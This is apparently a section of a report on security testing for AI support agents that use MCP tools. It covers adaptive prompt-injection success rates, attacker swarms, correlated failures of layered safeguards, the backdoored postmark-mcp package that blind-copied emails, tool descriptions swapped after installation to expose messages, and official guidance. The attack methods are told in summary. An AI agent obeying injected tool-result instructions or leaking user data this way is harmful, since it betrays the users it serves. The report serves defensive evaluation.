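Adapted attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones against newer models. Chen and colleagues started with injections, most of them found on live websites, and let an attacker revise each one up to 64 times. The originals succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised versions on 30.66% to 95.41%. Actions were harder to cause than false answers. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven agents, attacks succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where the attacker wanted to influence its answer, but on 7.90% of those that required it to change something.

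They also put a detector in front of one agent. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, which would look excellent in a test with fixed attacks, but it only reduced the success rate of revised injections from 93.55% to 84.18%. The detector slowed the attacker down, and the difference was larger after eight attempts, when the success rate was 78.91% without it and 60.35% with it. On pages without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

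Attacks that use hostile images and page layouts also succeed more often when they are adapted to the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptation raised the attack success rate against a browser agent protected by SnapGuard from 15.9% to 80.6%.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used 16 cooperating agents as the attacker. They worked in pairs, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts, with 320 attempts in total for each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target model held out against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon:

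| Target model | After 150 attempts | After 320 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1–5% | 1% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had done well against the fixed Gray Swan attacks, but attacks in this test succeeded against it in 94 of 100 scenarios. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's goal a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure, which a model has less reason to refuse. They also switched off Google's protections outside the model. Their results show how readily a model follows instructions in a tool result rather than how often a finished product does harm.

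The result also depends on which model attacks. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon broke its own defences in 13% of scenarios. A company that tests with an older model may therefore miss attacks that a current one would find.

Rules enforced outside the model have held up better so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attacked Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard one. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls, and task success in the Slack tests fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The study used a single hand-written attack template, so the evidence is limited. The result is still plausible because rewording a ticket doesn't change a rule on recipients.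 An attacker who can't get past the rule will look for harm it permits, so the company's test has to include attempts such as false refund claims.

Few companies can organise hundreds of attackers themselves. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its public competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026 and now also runs a three-week bounty for attacks on agent products as companies deploy them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful competition attacks. The software is public, but most of the attack texts aren't, and the organisers run the full benchmark on request. The benchmark is a useful first check, but it only contains a fixed list of attacks.

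### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose the company protects outgoing email with a permission rule, a data label and a reviewing model, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get through. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and two of the three layers add no protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule of multiplying miss rates and says it needs correcting wherever failures aren't independent.

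For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state the exact share of attacks that both miss:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures on the same inputs. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1.

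Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such pairs on 560 agent actions that a gate should have blocked:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text-matching rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The judges tended to miss the same actions, while the rules and the judge mostly missed different ones. This is a reason to combine different mechanisms rather than add another model, but the rules still have to suit the task. They missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and database actions that their developers hadn't targeted. An extra rule pack cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Yang didn't test an adaptive attacker, so the close match with the prediction doesn't show that the system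 is safe against someone who looks for actions that both layers miss.

Yang's results also depended on whether a verdict of "review", which passes the decision to a person, counted as a catch. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if it did and 9.8% if it didn't. The company should count these verdicts as catches only to the extent that its reviewers stop harmful actions. In the study of permission prompts described earlier, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

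The support agent's layers share a weakness. The permission rule and the data label both rely on the customer's account to decide who may receive a record, so a thief who takes over the account gets past both. A reviewing model wouldn't flag an email to the registered address either. If 1% of attacks come through stolen accounts, the share of all attacks that gets through rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A fourth layer that relied on the same account wouldn't lower that share.

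Testing safeguards one at a time can overstate how well they work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven jailbreak safeguards and found that estimates based on separate measurements were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell. They predicted that the combined system would wrongly refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

### The postmark-mcp update

A company can pass every test and install a harmful update the next day. Users of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, received such an update in September 2025.

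Postmark, an email delivery company, has its own MCP server. An impostor copied the server's code from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Postmark, which had never published its server there, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the backdoor was a single line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

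ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. If that is right, the impostor built a respectable-looking version history in only two days. The package had about 1,500 weekly downloads before the security company Koi Security flagged it, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. Download counts include repeated and automated installations, so this isn't the number of victims. OSV added the package to its public database of harmful packages on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version appeared (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

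Suppose the support company had used this package as its email server. The server would have passed a conformance test, because it could still answer `send_email` correctly. The gateway would have approved an email to Ana, because the server added the second recipient only afterwards. The blind copy could have gone through the permitted mail provider, so the network limit wouldn't have stopped it. If the company had run its system-level test before installing the update, the test would have caught the hidden recipient on the first harmless ticket, because the fake mail provider records every recipient, including blind copies.

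### Changes without an update

A remote server can change its tool descriptions at any time, without the company installing anything. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless tool at installation and replaced its description with a hostile one after the second use. The client was also connected to a trusted WhatsApp server, and the new description led the client to expose the user's messages. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone reviewing the change.

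The model can also change. A newer version may resist attacks better, as the Gemini results suggest, but the company can't assume that the next one will, or that it will handle honest tickets equally well. The provider may also serve a different version from the one requested. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 and got an older model in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was a field in each response that named the model. The company should record that field for every call and raise an alert when it doesn't match the version tested.

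New combinations of tools can be dangerous even if no single part changes. The reporting agent was safe until a bridge gave it access to customer records. Adding one tool to a set of 20 creates 20 new pairs, and the company can't run a full test on each. It can check whether the new tool gives the agent a missing part of the lethal trifecta and, if so, focus its test attacks on that combination.

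Attackers change their methods, so a deployment needs retesting from time to time even if its parts stay the same. Chen and colleagues sorted injections from live websites by type, position on the page and goal. They found 42 new combinations in the first quarter of 2026, 72 in the second and 19 in the third.

### Pinning, signing, comparing and retesting

| Measure | What it establishes | What remains possible |
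|---|---|---|
| Pinning a package to an exact version and hash | The company runs the same file it approved | The approved file was already harmful |
| Signing a package | The holder of a key published it, and nobody altered it since | The publisher is malicious, or a thief has the key |
| Comparing tool definitions | The description and schema are the same as before | The code behind them has changed |
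| Retesting | The tested attacks fail on the changed system, within the statistical bound | Other attacks succeed |

Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept out the backdoor but left the company running an impostor's code. Requiring a signature would have helped only if the company had insisted on Postmark's key, because the impostor could have signed the package with a different one. Pinning also has to cover the packages a server depends on. It can't cover a remote server, because the operator can replace the code without users seeing the change.

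Pinning also delays security fixes. The NSA recommends an inventory of all MCP servers and tools with their versions, patch history and known problems. The company can use this inventory to see when a pinned version has become dangerous. If it keeps a copy of the old version, it can install an urgent fix after a short test instead of waiting for the full test.

Signatures can protect individual messages as well. In Microsoft's draft gateway specification, the sender computes a code from a secret key, the message, the time and a number used only once. The receiver rejects messages that are too old, repeated or altered. Sender and receiver hold the same key, so a valid code shows only that someone with the key produced the message. A malicious server with a valid key can still sign a poisoned tool description.

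The same draft has the gateway store a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint, of every tool's description and schema to detect alterations. If either changes, the gateway raises a critical alert. Even a corrected spelling mistake triggers the alert, so a person has to review the change. The company should block the tool until then. If the gateway only logs the alert and saves the new fingerprint, its next comparison will detect no change.

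How much to retest depends on the change. For a corrected spelling mistake, reading the changed text is enough. For a new server version, the company can rerun the honest tickets and its saved attacks and compare all recorded effects with those of the old version. A new model, prompt, permission or tool calls for the full test with freshly adapted attacks. Saved attacks work well for catching old faults that return, but they no longer give an unbiased estimate of risk once the company has used them to tune its defences.

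### What official and industry guidance asks

Official and industry guidance goes well beyond conformance, but it mostly lists controls instead of defining a test that a deployment must pass. The NSA asks deployers to audit server code under their strictest review procedure, prefer maintained projects, and run servers locally when they handle private data. It also recommends separating tools by the sensitivity of their data, filtering outgoing traffic, and scanning the company's network for unapproved servers. The scan matters for the support company because a worker can install a calendar server without telling anyone, and no test of the official deployment would include it.

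Some of the NSA's advice is hard for one company to follow alone. It recommends signing MCP messages and giving them an expiry time, but the protocol doesn't require either, so both sides have to add the same extension. The support company can do this for its own servers but not for a supplier's. Some of the NSA's criticism is also out of date, because the guidance was published in May 2026 and the July revision of MCP removed the sessions it criticizes.

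The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sorts almost 40 threats into 12 categories and assigns controls to each. The threats include servers with names that imitate genuine ones, as postmark-mcp did. The group recommends cryptographic checks on servers and rules for managing them throughout their use. This makes its list more useful for finding gaps in a test plan than the NSA's sheet, which is closer to a task list for an IT department.

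For protecting sessions and preventing replayed requests, the NSA refers deployers to the Application Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. These checks apply to any web service and are worth running on MCP servers, but they don't test whether a model obeys malicious instructions in a ticket. Kurakin and colleagues call prompt injection one of the top risks for agents, citing OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks in LLM applications.

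NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that frameworks of this kind assume components that behave predictably, whereas MCP puts an LLM at the centre of security decisions. NIST also works on agent testing, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation receives the full data from the competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark.

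None of these documents binds a private company by itself. The NSA offers its sheet "as is" and phrases its advice as recommendations, although it also issues security specifications for national security systems. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves legal compliance out of its paper. Even a MUST in Microsoft's draft applies only to developers who choose to implement the draft. A contract can make any of these documents compulsory, for example if a large customer requires its suppliers to meet OWASP's standard.

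The company does have to follow the law on customer data. In the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the protective measures work. The article doesn't specify a protocol or a number of test runs, so the company has to justify its own choices.
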